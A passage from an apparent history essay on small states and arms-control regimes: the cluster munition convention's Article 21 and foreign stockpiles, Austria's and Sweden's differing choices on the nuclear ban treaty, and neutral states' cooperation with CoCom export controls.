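At least 38 members and signatories say that Article 21 does not free them from the ban on assistance. On this view, a member may take part in a joint operation but may not deliberately help with a cluster strike. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which represents the campaigners, argues that the treaty cannot sensibly oblige a member to discourage a strike and also let it help carry one out. France, the Netherlands and Spain accept that the clause permits joint operations but have not said what help they may give. The permissive reading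 better fits the wording of paragraphs 3 and 4, while the strict one better fits paragraph 2 and the treaty's purpose. No court has settled the question, so each government follows its own reading.

### An officer in a coalition headquarters

Suppose an army major from a member state joins the planning staff of an American-led coalition. The major's government should already have told Washington about its treaty obligations and urged it not to use cluster munitions. What the major may then do depends on how one interprets the treaty's clause on joint operations.

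| What the major does | If Article 21 overrides the ban on assistance | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the staff and plans operations in general | Allowed | Allowed |
| Arranges transport or storage for American cluster shells | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Helps plan a strike in which Americans will fire them | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Asks an American battery to fire them | Allowed unless the major's own side alone chooses the munition | Forbidden |
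| Orders troops from the major's own country to fire them | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The fourth case shows how little paragraph 4 may restrict. An American battery has its own shells and its own commander, so the major will hardly ever have exclusive control over the choice of munition. If the major asks only for artillery fire on a ridge and the Americans choose cluster shells, the major has made no express request for them.

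British law closely follows the permissive reading of the clause. According to UnHerd (2023), British forces may refuel allied aircraft, store and transport equipment that may include cluster bombs, and train allied soldiers to use them. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) allows Canadian officers to direct operations in which an ally may use cluster munitions.

The clause has also affected what governments are willing to condemn. In discussions around the treaty's second review conference, held in 2020 and 2021, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Lithuania cited Article 21 when they argued against unequivocally condemning new use of cluster munitions. By September 2024 the members had agreed to condemn any use "by any actor and under any circumstances".

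### Did the clause save the treaty?

Defenders of Article 21 say it brought in American allies that would otherwise have stayed out. Members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and three American allies, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, accounted for about 71 per cent of the bomblets. If the clause was needed to get even two of those three to join, it probably prevented more harm than it permitted.

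The Cluster Munition Coalition objects that the clause was politically motivated and leaves member states unsure what help they may give. The landmine treaty is another reason to doubt that allies needed the clause, since nearly all of NATO signed that ban without one. But the comparison is imperfect because the United States has hardly used landmines since 1997, whereas shortly before the cluster munition ban it had used those weapons in two wars that its allies had joined.

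Neither side can show what Britain or Germany would have done without Article 21. The clause probably made it easier for them to sign, but a national law like the one Britain passed after the landmine treaty might have been enough. Without the clause in the treaty itself, countries that wanted to help an ally use cluster munitions would have found it much harder to justify doing so.

### American stocks in Britain and Germany

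The treaty is also weaker than the landmine ban on foreign stocks. The landmine treaty requires members to destroy mines under their "jurisdiction or control", while this one requires them to destroy only cluster munitions under their "jurisdiction and control". A government can therefore argue that it need not destroy American shells at a base on its soil because they are outside its control. The definition of "transfer" involves a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement, so an American convoy carrying American shells across a member's territory may not count. At least 34 members and signatories nevertheless consider the storage and transit of foreign cluster munitions illegal. Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden are among the seven members that have supported the opposite view.

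The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway in 2010. Britain announced the same year that no foreign stocks remained on its territory. The US State Department's *Cable 09STATE52368* (2009) describes an earlier private British proposal to let existing American stocks stay until 2013, including any on Diego Garcia, and to allow temporary storage for specific missions after that. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, approved the use of this loophole, and officials concealed it from Parliament, according to The Guardian's *WikiLeaks cables* (2010). The stocks left well before 2013. Britain did restrict its ally, but it privately offered an exception, much as Denmark had done over Thule.

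American cluster munitions stayed in Germany after it joined the convention. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, largely because ordinary artillery shells were running short. The German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said that Germany, as a member, opposed sending them. A year later the German broadcaster ARD reported that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany. A US Army spokesperson confirmed the storage in writing, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

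*US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024) reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told ARD he knew nothing about the storage or transport of the weapons. The government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it knew of no American stocks or shipments beyond what the media had reported. Germany is one of the 38 governments that reject the permissive reading of Article 21, but it has not taken a side in the dispute about transit, and claiming not to know about the shipments allowed it to avoid doing so.

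In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Bulgaria belongs to the treaty banning these weapons and has declared that the treaty forbids both assistance and transit. By its own reading, it should stop a Bulgarian company from taking part.

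### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first annual United Nations resolution supporting the ban. It gave notice of withdrawal on 6 September 2024, four days before the members' yearly meeting, and left on 6 March 2025. No country had previously withdrawn from this convention or from any comparable humanitarian treaty banning an entire class of weapon. Lithuania's stated reasons included that no other state in its region had joined the treaty after it did and that Russia was using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. It promised to buy modern types with self-destruct features.

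At least 47 states, including Britain, Canada and Norway, expressed regret or concern at Lithuania's withdrawal, but it seems to have faced no other penalty. Nearby Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland never joined the treaty. As of September 2026, Lithuania was still the only country to have withdrawn, and Vanuatu's accession had brought the membership back to 112. More countries left the landmine ban. Germany is building up a brigade in Lithuania, so if Lithuania buys cluster munitions, German officers will have to apply Article 21 when they work with Lithuanian forces.

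Lithuania complained about losing the weapon itself, which has also been the main disadvantage for other members. There is no sign that the United States withdrew a defence promise, training, arms sales or trade from any member for joining. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members belong to the treaty. Their armies gave up a weapon that Ukraine has found useful against Russian troops, and it is too early to say how much that would matter in a war of their own.

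### Use outside the treaty

No member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. Within weeks of the Dublin conference, the US Defense Department announced that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Trump administration dropped that deadline in November 2017. American forces used the weapon in Iraq in 2003 and then in a single strike in Yemen in 2009.

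The treaty is only partly responsible for this restraint. American defence officials had already required new submunitions to meet the 1 per cent standard before Norway started the talks, and precision weapons gave commanders alternatives. Stigma is easier to see in the arms business. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making its cluster bomb, and said that the "political environment" had made it difficult to get sales approved. Singapore's only producer stopped making cluster munitions partly because investors kept asking about them.

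States outside the treaty have shown less restraint since Russia invaded Ukraine. Both armies there have used cluster munitions, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Iran, Myanmar and Thailand have also used them recently. The Cluster Munition Coalition recorded 1,063 casualties for 2025, one of its highest annual totals, and at least 927 of them were in Ukraine.

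In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. That December the United States voted against the annual United Nations resolution for the first time; Russia was the only other country opposed. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, which the coalition's researchers could not verify. If American forces did use them there, it would be their first known use since the strike in Yemen.

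## The nuclear ban treaty, which Austria joined and Sweden did not

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions let America's allies give up the weapons and still fight beside American forces that kept them. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has no such clause, and no NATO member has joined it. The decision was harder for countries that worked closely with NATO from outside. Austria and Sweden both belonged to the European Union, took part in NATO's partnership programmes and voted for the treaty's text. Austria ratified it ten months later. After a warning from the American defence secretary, Sweden's government ordered an inquiry and decided in 2019 not to sign.

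### What the treaty forbids

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Most of this was not new for Austria or Sweden, because nearly every country without nuclear weapons had already promised not to acquire any under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In return, the five countries that the older treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The campaign for a ban grew out of frustration at how little they had done, and the new treaty gives them no special status.

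Members also may not let anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The landmine and cluster munition treaties contain nearly the same phrase, but it matters more here because extended deterrence depends on help from the allies it protects. Most independent experts believe that Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American nuclear bombs, and some of these countries keep aircraft and crews ready to drop them. Other allies would escort the bombers. Every NATO member has endorsed a strategy that relies on nuclear weapons, which could count as encouragement on a strict reading.

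A NATO member could perhaps join the ban by renouncing nuclear protection, since the alliance's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. It would then be telling its allies that its own soldiers could not lawfully support their strategy. Lundin (2019), in *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde*, the report of the Swedish inquiry, also objected that a country that joins must give up nuclear protection at once, while the weapons it fears remain until their owners agree to disarm.

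The treaty does not mention visiting ships or aircraft. New Zealand, which joined in 2018, has stricter rules on them in its own law.

### From Oslo to Vienna

Norway started the process that led to the ban. In March 2013 it invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Doctors and relief agencies knew more about this than strategists did, and small states could discuss it on equal terms with large ones. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away. Mexico hosted a second conference in February 2014, and Austria hosted a third that December, which the United States and Britain attended.

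At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" that left nuclear weapons without a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. More than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. In October 2016 Austria, Mexico and several other countries proposed a United Nations resolution to open negotiations the next year. The nuclear powers could not block it because the General Assembly decides by vote. The landmine campaigners had left the United Nations to escape the consensus rule, but Austria avoided the rule by working through the General Assembly.

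### The American paper and the ally that came

A week before governments voted on the resolution, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no. Its main concern, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017), was that a ban signed by allies or partners could create legal obstacles to operations that support extended deterrence. Carnegie added that a ban might increase pressure on host countries to send the American bombs home, or not to replace the aircraft that carry them. Every ally except the Netherlands voted no, according to *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty.

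The Dutch government abstained because its parliament wanted it to support a ban. After a parliamentary motion in April 2016, it was also the only one of NATO's 29 governments to attend the negotiations, according to the London think tank Chatham House (2021). On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, Singapore abstained and the Netherlands cast the only vote against. One reason the Dutch gave was that the text was incompatible with NATO membership, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. The no vote satisfied the country's allies, and there is no sign that Washington punished it for attending.

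Norway did not attend the talks that its own conference had led to. The Conservative-led government that took office in October 2013 lost interest in a ban and voted against holding negotiations in 2016. Later Norwegian governments sent observers to the treaty members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, while saying this was not a step towards joining, and did not attend in 2025. In *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026), two Norwegian campaign groups report that Norway was also absent when the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November.

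Espen Barth Eide was foreign minister when Norway hosted the Oslo conference, and he is foreign minister again. He argues that NATO must keep a credible nuclear deterrent while Russia has nuclear weapons, and that joining the ban would conflict with Norway's commitments to the alliance. He stood by the landmine ban in 2025, but his government does not believe that NATO can defend Norway without nuclear weapons.

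### Austria ratifies

Austria signed the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in May 2018. Its constitution has committed it to permanent neutrality since 1955, and a constitutional law of 1999 already banned nuclear weapons from its territory. Joining therefore required hardly any change at home.

Austria had no American security guarantee to lose. It stayed in NATO's partnership programme, kept its soldiers in the alliance's force in Kosovo and went on buying American Black Hawk helicopters. In 2022 its army began a training partnership with the Vermont National Guard. Donald Trump received the Austrian chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, at the White House in February 2019, the first such visit in more than thirteen years. New American steel tariffs took effect for Austria about three weeks after it ratified the treaty, but they covered the whole European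 Union, including Sweden.

Austria seems to have incurred none of the five kinds of cost. American diplomats may have complained in private, but other NATO partners, including Ireland, Malta, New Zealand and Kazakhstan, also joined the ban and remained partners.

### The Mattis letter

Sweden proposed some twenty amendments during the negotiations, including a definition of nuclear weapons and a more precise ban on assistance, and the other governments rejected most of them. It voted for the treaty anyway. According to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Inquiry into the consequences of a possible Swedish accession* (2017), Sweden said at the time that parts of the text were not what it wanted and that it would consider the matter further.

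Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, wanted to sign the treaty. In August 2017 she wrote that the government intended to sign, and that an initial assessment showed cooperation with NATO, the United States, France and Britain could continue. The defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, reportedly disagreed, and the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, kept quiet, according to RUSI's *Sweden's Choice*.

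Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary, wrote to Hultqvist at the end of that month. Svenska Dagbladet understood the letter to mean that signing the treaty would affect peacetime defence cooperation and the possibility of American military support in a crisis, as quoted in The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty* (2017). Dagens Nyheter reported that signing would prevent Sweden from joining NATO later. It added that Sweden's place in a privileged group of NATO partners was due for renewal in October, and cited a source who feared for joint projects with the Swedish arms maker Saab.

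The Pentagon would not discuss the letter but said the treaty could affect its ability to cooperate with countries that joined. Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017) quotes Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO policy, who doubted that Washington would carry out such a threat. He said Sweden was a close friend "in a dangerous neighborhood" and that downgrading the relationship would harm American security. Three months earlier, Mattis had called Sweden "a friend and an ally", according to ICDS's *More Allied than a NATO Ally?* (2017). In September, two weeks after the letter arrived, more than a thousand American soldiers came to Sweden for a large exercise.

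British and German officials gave similar warnings, according to ICAN's *Swedish Foreign Minister wants to sign the ban*. In the same piece, a Swedish campaigner objects that none of Sweden's cooperation with NATO or the United States involved nuclear weapons. NATO's secretary general told Dagens Nyheter that Sweden's relations with the alliance could weaken. In January 2018 Kay Bailey Hutchison, the American ambassador to NATO, said that signing would cause problems at NATO. "We do not care about threats," Wallström replied, according to Daily Sabah's *Sweden defies US, NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty* (2018).

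### The inquiry says no

The Swedish government put off the decision. In October 2017 it asked Lars-Erik Lundin, a retired ambassador, to study what joining would mean for Sweden. His report, delivered in January 2019, four months after a general election, advised Sweden not to sign or join the treaty "in its present form".

Some of Lundin's reasons concerned disarmament. The ban has no inspection system of its own and does not require members to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty against nuclear tests. It also does not mention the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency developed in the 1990s after failing to detect Iraq's weapons programme. Sweden had worked for decades to strengthen these arrangements. Lundin also thought that joining would put Sweden in a small minority within the European Union and make it less useful as a go-between.

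The other reasons concerned Sweden's own safety. Lundin judged that much of the treaty's effect would hardly matter if Sweden were situated like most signatories, but it was in "a particularly exposed geostrategic location". Almost all its neighbours and partners in NATO would take its accession as a criticism of their strategy, and "Sweden would no longer be perceived as like-minded." The alliance would still plan for a war around the Baltic, but it would give less regard to Swedish interests and tell Sweden less. Uncertainty about the ban on assistance could also delay exercises and foreign military visits, and discourage firms from signing long contracts. Lundin did not think the landmine and cluster munition treaties offered much guidance on what counted as assistance.

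The withdrawal clause was another problem. A member must give twelve months' notice and, as under the landmine ban, cannot leave during a war. A country that saw a nuclear threat coming might therefore feel it had to leave early, which could make the crisis worse.

Supporters of the treaty attacked the inquiry's methods. ICAN's *The Swedish TPNW Inquiry* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said a scientific journal would have rejected the inquiry for "substandard records", and that Swedish scholars complained that it reported people's opinions without their reasons. This complaint is fair for the predictions of what NATO governments would do, because those governments had an interest in sounding severe when Lundin interviewed them. It matters less for the points about inspections and withdrawal, which anyone can check against the treaty.

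On 12 July 2019 Wallström announced that the government would not sign the treaty "as it stands now", according to Business Standard's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019). She said the treaty lacked a clear definition of the weapons it covered. The government also had a domestic reason to drop the matter, because since January it had depended on two centre-right parties that wanted Sweden to join NATO.

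### What the two countries can show

Washington had much more to withhold from Sweden than from Austria, and more reason to care what Sweden did, so it would be wrong to conclude that Sweden gave in to a threat that Austria ignored. Austria's neutrality rules out joining NATO, so it had no reason to fear losing the chance to join. It is surrounded by NATO countries, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and is hundreds of kilometres from Russia. Sweden faces Russia across the Baltic and had spent the years since the annexation of Crimea preparing to receive American help in a war. Saab was also bidding with Boeing to build a training aircraft for the US Air Force, a contract they won in 2018.

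Finland, like Sweden, cooperated closely with NATO from outside the alliance, and it shares a long land border with Russia. Ortengren and Salmi note that it did not take part in the negotiations or intend to sign, and no comparable American letter to Helsinki is known. Lundin reports that Finland justified its decision on disarmament grounds and did not mention keeping open the option of NATO membership. Finland's choice suggests that a country in Sweden's position might well have stayed out without any warning. Kazakhstan does not fit any rule based on location or alliances, since it borders Russia, belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and ratified the ban in 2019. But the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of nuclear tests there, and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited.

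The Mattis letter probably had its effect by helping Swedes who already opposed signing, much as American statements helped Schlüter in Denmark in 1988. It also influenced the inquiry, because Lundin took the stated positions of the United States, France and Britain as good evidence that joining would harm Sweden. Whether the three countries would have penalized Sweden is unknown, but there was reason to take the warning seriously, since New Zealand's cabinet had wrongly expected mild consequences in 1985.

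Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the case for caution. Sweden applied to join NATO that May and became a member in March 2024. Lundin had written that joining the ban would "without any doubt" prevent NATO membership while the treaty stayed as it was and NATO remained a nuclear alliance. This was an overstatement, because Sweden could have left the treaty with a year's notice, and it waited almost two years for Turkey and Hungary to approve its application. Even so, for the first year of the war Sweden would have been legally bound to reject the nuclear protection it was seeking.

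### Members, and a letter asking them to leave

In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the fifty ratifications it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it, saying "you have made a strategic error" and asking them to withdraw, according to The Times of Israel's *US urges countries to withdraw from UN nuclear ban treaty*. The letter also claimed that all five original nuclear powers and the NATO allies were united against the treaty's possible effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). The fiftieth ratification came within days, the treaty took effect in January 2021, and no country has withdrawn.

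The treaty now has 75 members and another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified, together just over half the world's states. Austria hosted the members' first meeting in June 2022. They held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, they attack "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and call on all other states to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, did not attend (Asagiri, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*, 2026). It had also stayed away in 2025, despite strong pressure at home after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize.

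### A ban without the nuclear powers

Critics say the treaty changes nothing because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It has not removed any warheads. More than 12,000 remain, and the president of the United Nations General Assembly told the review conference that the total was likely to grow. None of America's allies has given up extended deterrence because of the treaty, and Finland and Sweden, which stayed out of it, have since joined NATO. Lundin also doubted that public shame would have much effect for the foreseeable future in countries with weak democratic institutions, so it would mainly put pressure on the West.

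ICAN answers that the United States would not have lobbied so hard against a treaty it thought harmless. The 2016 paper shows that American officials expected the treaty to have consequences even if no nuclear power took part. But they were worried about allies and close partners joining, and apart from Austria and a few others, most did not. The lobbying is therefore better evidence of the treaty's potential effects than of its actual ones.

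There is some evidence that the treaty has affected investors. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. Its chair cited changes in society, including at the international level. The timing is consistent with the treaty having influenced ABP, but other funds, including Norway's state oil fund, had excluded nuclear weapons long before the treaty. Investors also have less power over makers of nuclear weapons than over makers of cluster munitions, because firms that build nuclear missiles and submarines can rely on their own governments to buy them.

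The treaty has also given its supporters a text to cite in other negotiations. A late draft at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still mentioned the ban after negotiators had cut much of the stronger language on disarmament, according to UN Press' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

Members can at least help people harmed by nuclear explosions without waiting for the nuclear powers. The treaty requires them to assist victims of nuclear use and testing in their own territory and to clean up contaminated land. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), members agreed in New York to set up an international mechanism for this work but put off creating the trust fund that would help pay for it.

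## Neutral states and Western export controls

Austria could ratify the nuclear ban without risking an American promise of defence, because as a neutral country it had none. Neutrality helped Austria much less in the 1980s, when the United States wanted Austrian customs officers to stop computers on their way to Hungary. From 1949 the United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc. They needed the cooperation of Europe's neutral countries, which could buy such goods in the West and resell them in the East. Switzerland, Sweden and Austria all declined to join the embargo but largely observed it.

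### The committee in Paris

The United States put strict controls on its trade with communist countries in 1948. At meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, it and the European members of NATO, except Iceland, set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Japan joined a few years later. CoCom had no founding treaty, and at first its members kept it secret. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. According to the US National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), members needed every other member's consent to sell the most advanced listed goods to the Soviet bloc, but each government could decide for itself about the least sensitive ones.

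Switzerland and Sweden could make many of the things that CoCom members had agreed not to sell. If they took the orders, the embargo would fail, and firms in NATO countries would object to losing the business. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses American, British, Nordic and CoCom archives to show that Western governments wanted what they called "parallel action" from the neutrals. An embargo also raises the price of forbidden goods, which rewards middlemen. Stankovsky (1990), in *Österreich und das COCOM*, thought Austria was especially well placed to act as one because of its location, its ties to eastern Europe and its large imports of advanced technology.

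### Rules that travel with the goods

American law dealt with the middlemen through re-export controls. The United States claimed authority over American products anywhere in the world, foreign products that contained American parts, and some foreign products made directly from American technical data, even if they contained no American parts. A Swiss firm that built an instrument around a controlled American component might therefore need permission from Washington to sell it to Poland. The rule on technical data applied mainly to sales to communist countries, and it mostly affected industrial countries outside CoCom, such as Switzerland, Sweden and Austria. Washington has since used a similar rule against sales of chip-making machines to China.

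The United States could fine a foreign firm up to $100,000 for each violation in national security cases. The more serious threat was being put on a published list of firms that no one was allowed to supply with American goods. A company that broke this ban risked being listed itself. Britain, France and Canada passed laws to protect themselves from the reach of American law, and West Germany and Japan also objected to it. Unlike the neutrals, however, all five belonged to CoCom and had a say in what went on its list of controlled goods.

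Neutral governments cooperated through import certificates. A firm that wanted a controlled American product promised its government not to re-export it without permission. The government certified the promise, and the American seller used the certificate to get an export licence. A second document could confirm that the goods had arrived. On paper, the neutral government was only recording a promise by one of its companies.

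### Switzerland's oral agreement

Swiss officials warned the Americans in 1949 that if their talks became public, Switzerland would have to deny any intention of cooperating. The government nevertheless agreed to control re-exports and to hold its own strategic exports to eastern Europe at their "normal" level, defined as that of 1949–50. It had used the same principle with both sides in the Second World War. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States was not, and it blocked many Swiss purchases of essential American goods.

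The Swiss invited an American delegation to Bern in July 1951. The Swiss proposed quotas that included $1 million worth of embargoed goods Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds. In a telegram on 3 July, Patterson, the American minister in Bern, called the Swiss idea of normal trade "wholly unacceptable". At the first meeting the Swiss insisted that nobody had officially given them the original embargo list. The Americans answered that France had done so on CoCom's behalf the year before, according to the next day's telegram, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*.

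On 23 July, Switzerland and the United States reached a compromise, known as the Hotz-Linder agreement after the chief negotiators. Under this oral gentlemen's agreement, Switzerland cut its exports of many strategic goods from a "normal" to an "essential" level. These limits were a little looser than CoCom's. In return, Switzerland could expect to go on buying what it needed from the United States.

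The agreement cost Switzerland little, though machinery exports suffered. Swiss trade with the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949, and in 1952 Swiss exporters did not even use up the essential quotas. The government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its own embargo, but it went on restricting the trade more strictly than the Soviet Union wanted.

### Sweden and the Datasaab affair

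Sweden agreed in October 1950 to stop re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The Americans also wanted limits on exports of Swedish-made goods, and they delayed deliveries of strategic materials to Sweden until it agreed. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official. Sweden gave general assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods and would avoid selling its own to communist countries where possible.

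Swedish firms then had to turn down orders for listed goods unless the government approved, and to hide the reason by telling customers that they lacked capacity or raw materials. SKF, a ball-bearing maker that the Americans had pressed directly, restricted its sales more than its competitors in CoCom countries did. Polish buyers who could not get bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries.

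The Datasaab affair tested this arrangement thirty years later. In the 1970s Datasaab, a Swedish computer firm, won a Soviet contract for an air traffic control system that used American electronics. American investigators concluded that the firm had supplied the Soviet Union with technology that its American licences did not cover. According to the headings of a CIA digest of translated articles, the business weekly Veckans Affärer reported in November 1981 that the Swedish government itself had broken a technology agreement with the United States.

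Another Swedish company, the telecommunications firm Ericsson, had bought Datasaab by then. In 1984 it settled the case over Datasaab's sale to the Soviet Union, paying the US Commerce Department a civil penalty of about $3.1 million, a record at the time. Ericsson could have refused, but it needed American components, and being put on the list of banned customers would have cost it far more.

Sweden had no general ban on re-exporting foreign high technology when Datasaab made its deliveries. In 1986 the government issued rules that made it an offence to re-export such goods in breach of the supplying country's conditions. In practice Sweden had agreed to enforce American licence conditions in its own courts, though the rules looked neutral because they did not name the Soviet bloc. By September 1987 Sweden, like Switzerland, had preferential treatment in American licensing.

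### Austria adopts the list

Austria's dependence was the most obvious of the three. In February 1956, four months after parliament declared the country neutral, the foreign minister, Leopold Figl, told the cabinet that "the instinct for economic self-preservation" required Austria to observe the embargo, or it might be embargoed itself. Rathkolb's *Austria* (2006) cites this from the Austrian files, along with the chancellor's failed attempt in 1958 to get American permission for the sale of a $1.9 million rolling mill to Czechoslovakia.

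Austria had used import certificates since 1954, but no law backed them. If a firm broke its promise, the ministry could only inform the country that had supplied the goods. This caused little trouble in the 1970s, when relations between the blocs were better. In the autumn of 1982, two Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, publicly accused Austria of letting strategic technology through to the Warsaw Pact. One American agent told the Wall Street Journal, "I dislike the Russians, but I hate the Austrians." The US Commerce Department also claimed that 15 per cent of the firms and business people it had refused licences for sales to the East were based in Austria.

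The United States could hurt Austria in two ways. The first was through bulk licences, which let American manufacturers supply approved foreign customers without applying for each shipment. Austria feared that Washington would remove it from the list of eligible countries. Individual licences took a long time, so Austrian firms would have fallen behind their Swiss and Swedish competitors. The second was through a chip factory planned for Unterpremstätten. VOEST, the struggling state-owned steelmaker, could not lay off its workers and was looking for new products, so it had agreed to build the factory with an American company, AMI, which would hold 51 per cent. Washington attached strict conditions to the technology licences.

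Austria's politicians long rejected the accusations, and its officials waited to see what Switzerland would do. The chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, refused to ban exports of technology made in Austria. An amendment to the trade law took effect on 9 January 1985 and gave the import certificate legal force. Breaking the certificate's conditions could now bring a fine or up to two years in prison, and anyone who bought the imported goods inside Austria had to accept the same conditions. Computer exports also needed a licence.

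The Americans were still not satisfied, mainly because of goods that only passed through Austria. Ronald Reagan raised this with the Austrian ambassador, Thomas Klestil, on 27 April 1987. American officials admitted in their briefing notes for the meeting that Austrian officials "bent the rules" in 1985 to stop some of these shipments, and that the same approach had failed to stop many others in 1986. That July the two governments agreed on changes, recorded in an unsigned 12-page memorandum. From the beginning of 1988, an annex to Austria's trade law reproduced the CoCom list.

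| Export from Austria to the Soviet bloc | Early 1980s | From January 1985 | From January 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American computer imported with a certificate | Breaks a promise, but no penalty in Austria | Needs official consent | Needs a licence |
| An Austrian machine made with controlled American goods | Unclear | Needs official consent, in practice judged by the CoCom list | Needs a licence if listed |
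| A listed machine made entirely in Austria | Free | Free, except computers | Needs a licence, which politicians said Austria would always grant |
| Listed goods passing through in transit | Officials have no power to stop them | Officials have no power to stop them | Needs a licence |

Austria's neutrality made the new law more cumbersome. Because Austria could not openly aim it at the East, exporters needed a licence for listed goods even if the customer was in West Germany. By October 1989 customs offices were approving nearly all such sales to western Europe automatically.

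Austria got its chip factory, which a successor company still runs, and faster decisions on American licences. But as of March 1990, it was still waiting for "5(k)" treatment, named after a section of American export law. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) defines this as the licensing terms that CoCom members received automatically, extended to non-members that promised effective controls. In July 1989 the United States dropped the licence requirement for much advanced technology going to CoCom countries, Switzerland and Finland, but not Austria or Sweden.

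Stankovsky judged that taking part in the embargo did not harm Austria's exports to the East. High technology made up only 3.8 per cent of them in 1986, against 21.2 per cent for Switzerland. Stankovsky also thought that the Soviet bloc lost little by Austria's participation, because if Austria had refused to cooperate, the Americans would have stopped sending it the goods that it might have passed on. A refusal therefore could not have kept the trade going, and it would also have deprived Austria's own industry of those goods.

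### What neutrality did not cover

Because these countries were neutral, the United States did not expect them to host its missiles, admit its nuclear-armed ships or fight beside it, as it expected of its allies. But neutrality gave them no right to another country's computer chips. Washington could put pressure on Austria simply by no longer issuing export licences, which broke no promise and needed nobody's agreement.

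International law neither required nor forbade the neutrals to restrict their trade, since the Cold War was not legally a war. Stankovsky argues that Austria would have contradicted its neutrality by openly joining the embargo, but also by becoming a channel for evading it. The neutral governments therefore cared a great deal about the form of their policy. The historian Birgit Karlsson, quoted by Jensen-Eriksen, found that Sweden cared more about the form of the policy than its contents, while the United States cared more about the contents.

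American pressure explains only part of the cooperation. A British official thought the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and many Finnish industrialists were strongly anti-communist. Sweden was secretly cooperating with the American and British armed forces. Still, Sweden and Switzerland made further concessions only after the Americans had held back supplies.

Staying outside CoCom had mixed results. The neutrals supplied about half of all non-communist exports to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still nearly 40 per cent at the end of the 1950s. Their looser rules helped, and communist buyers seem to have found neutral suppliers less threatening. But the neutrals had to keep proving they could be trusted, and each negotiated with Washington alone. Denmark, a member, could join other small members in blocking American proposals, and Karlsson thinks it had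 a fairly independent trade policy as a result.

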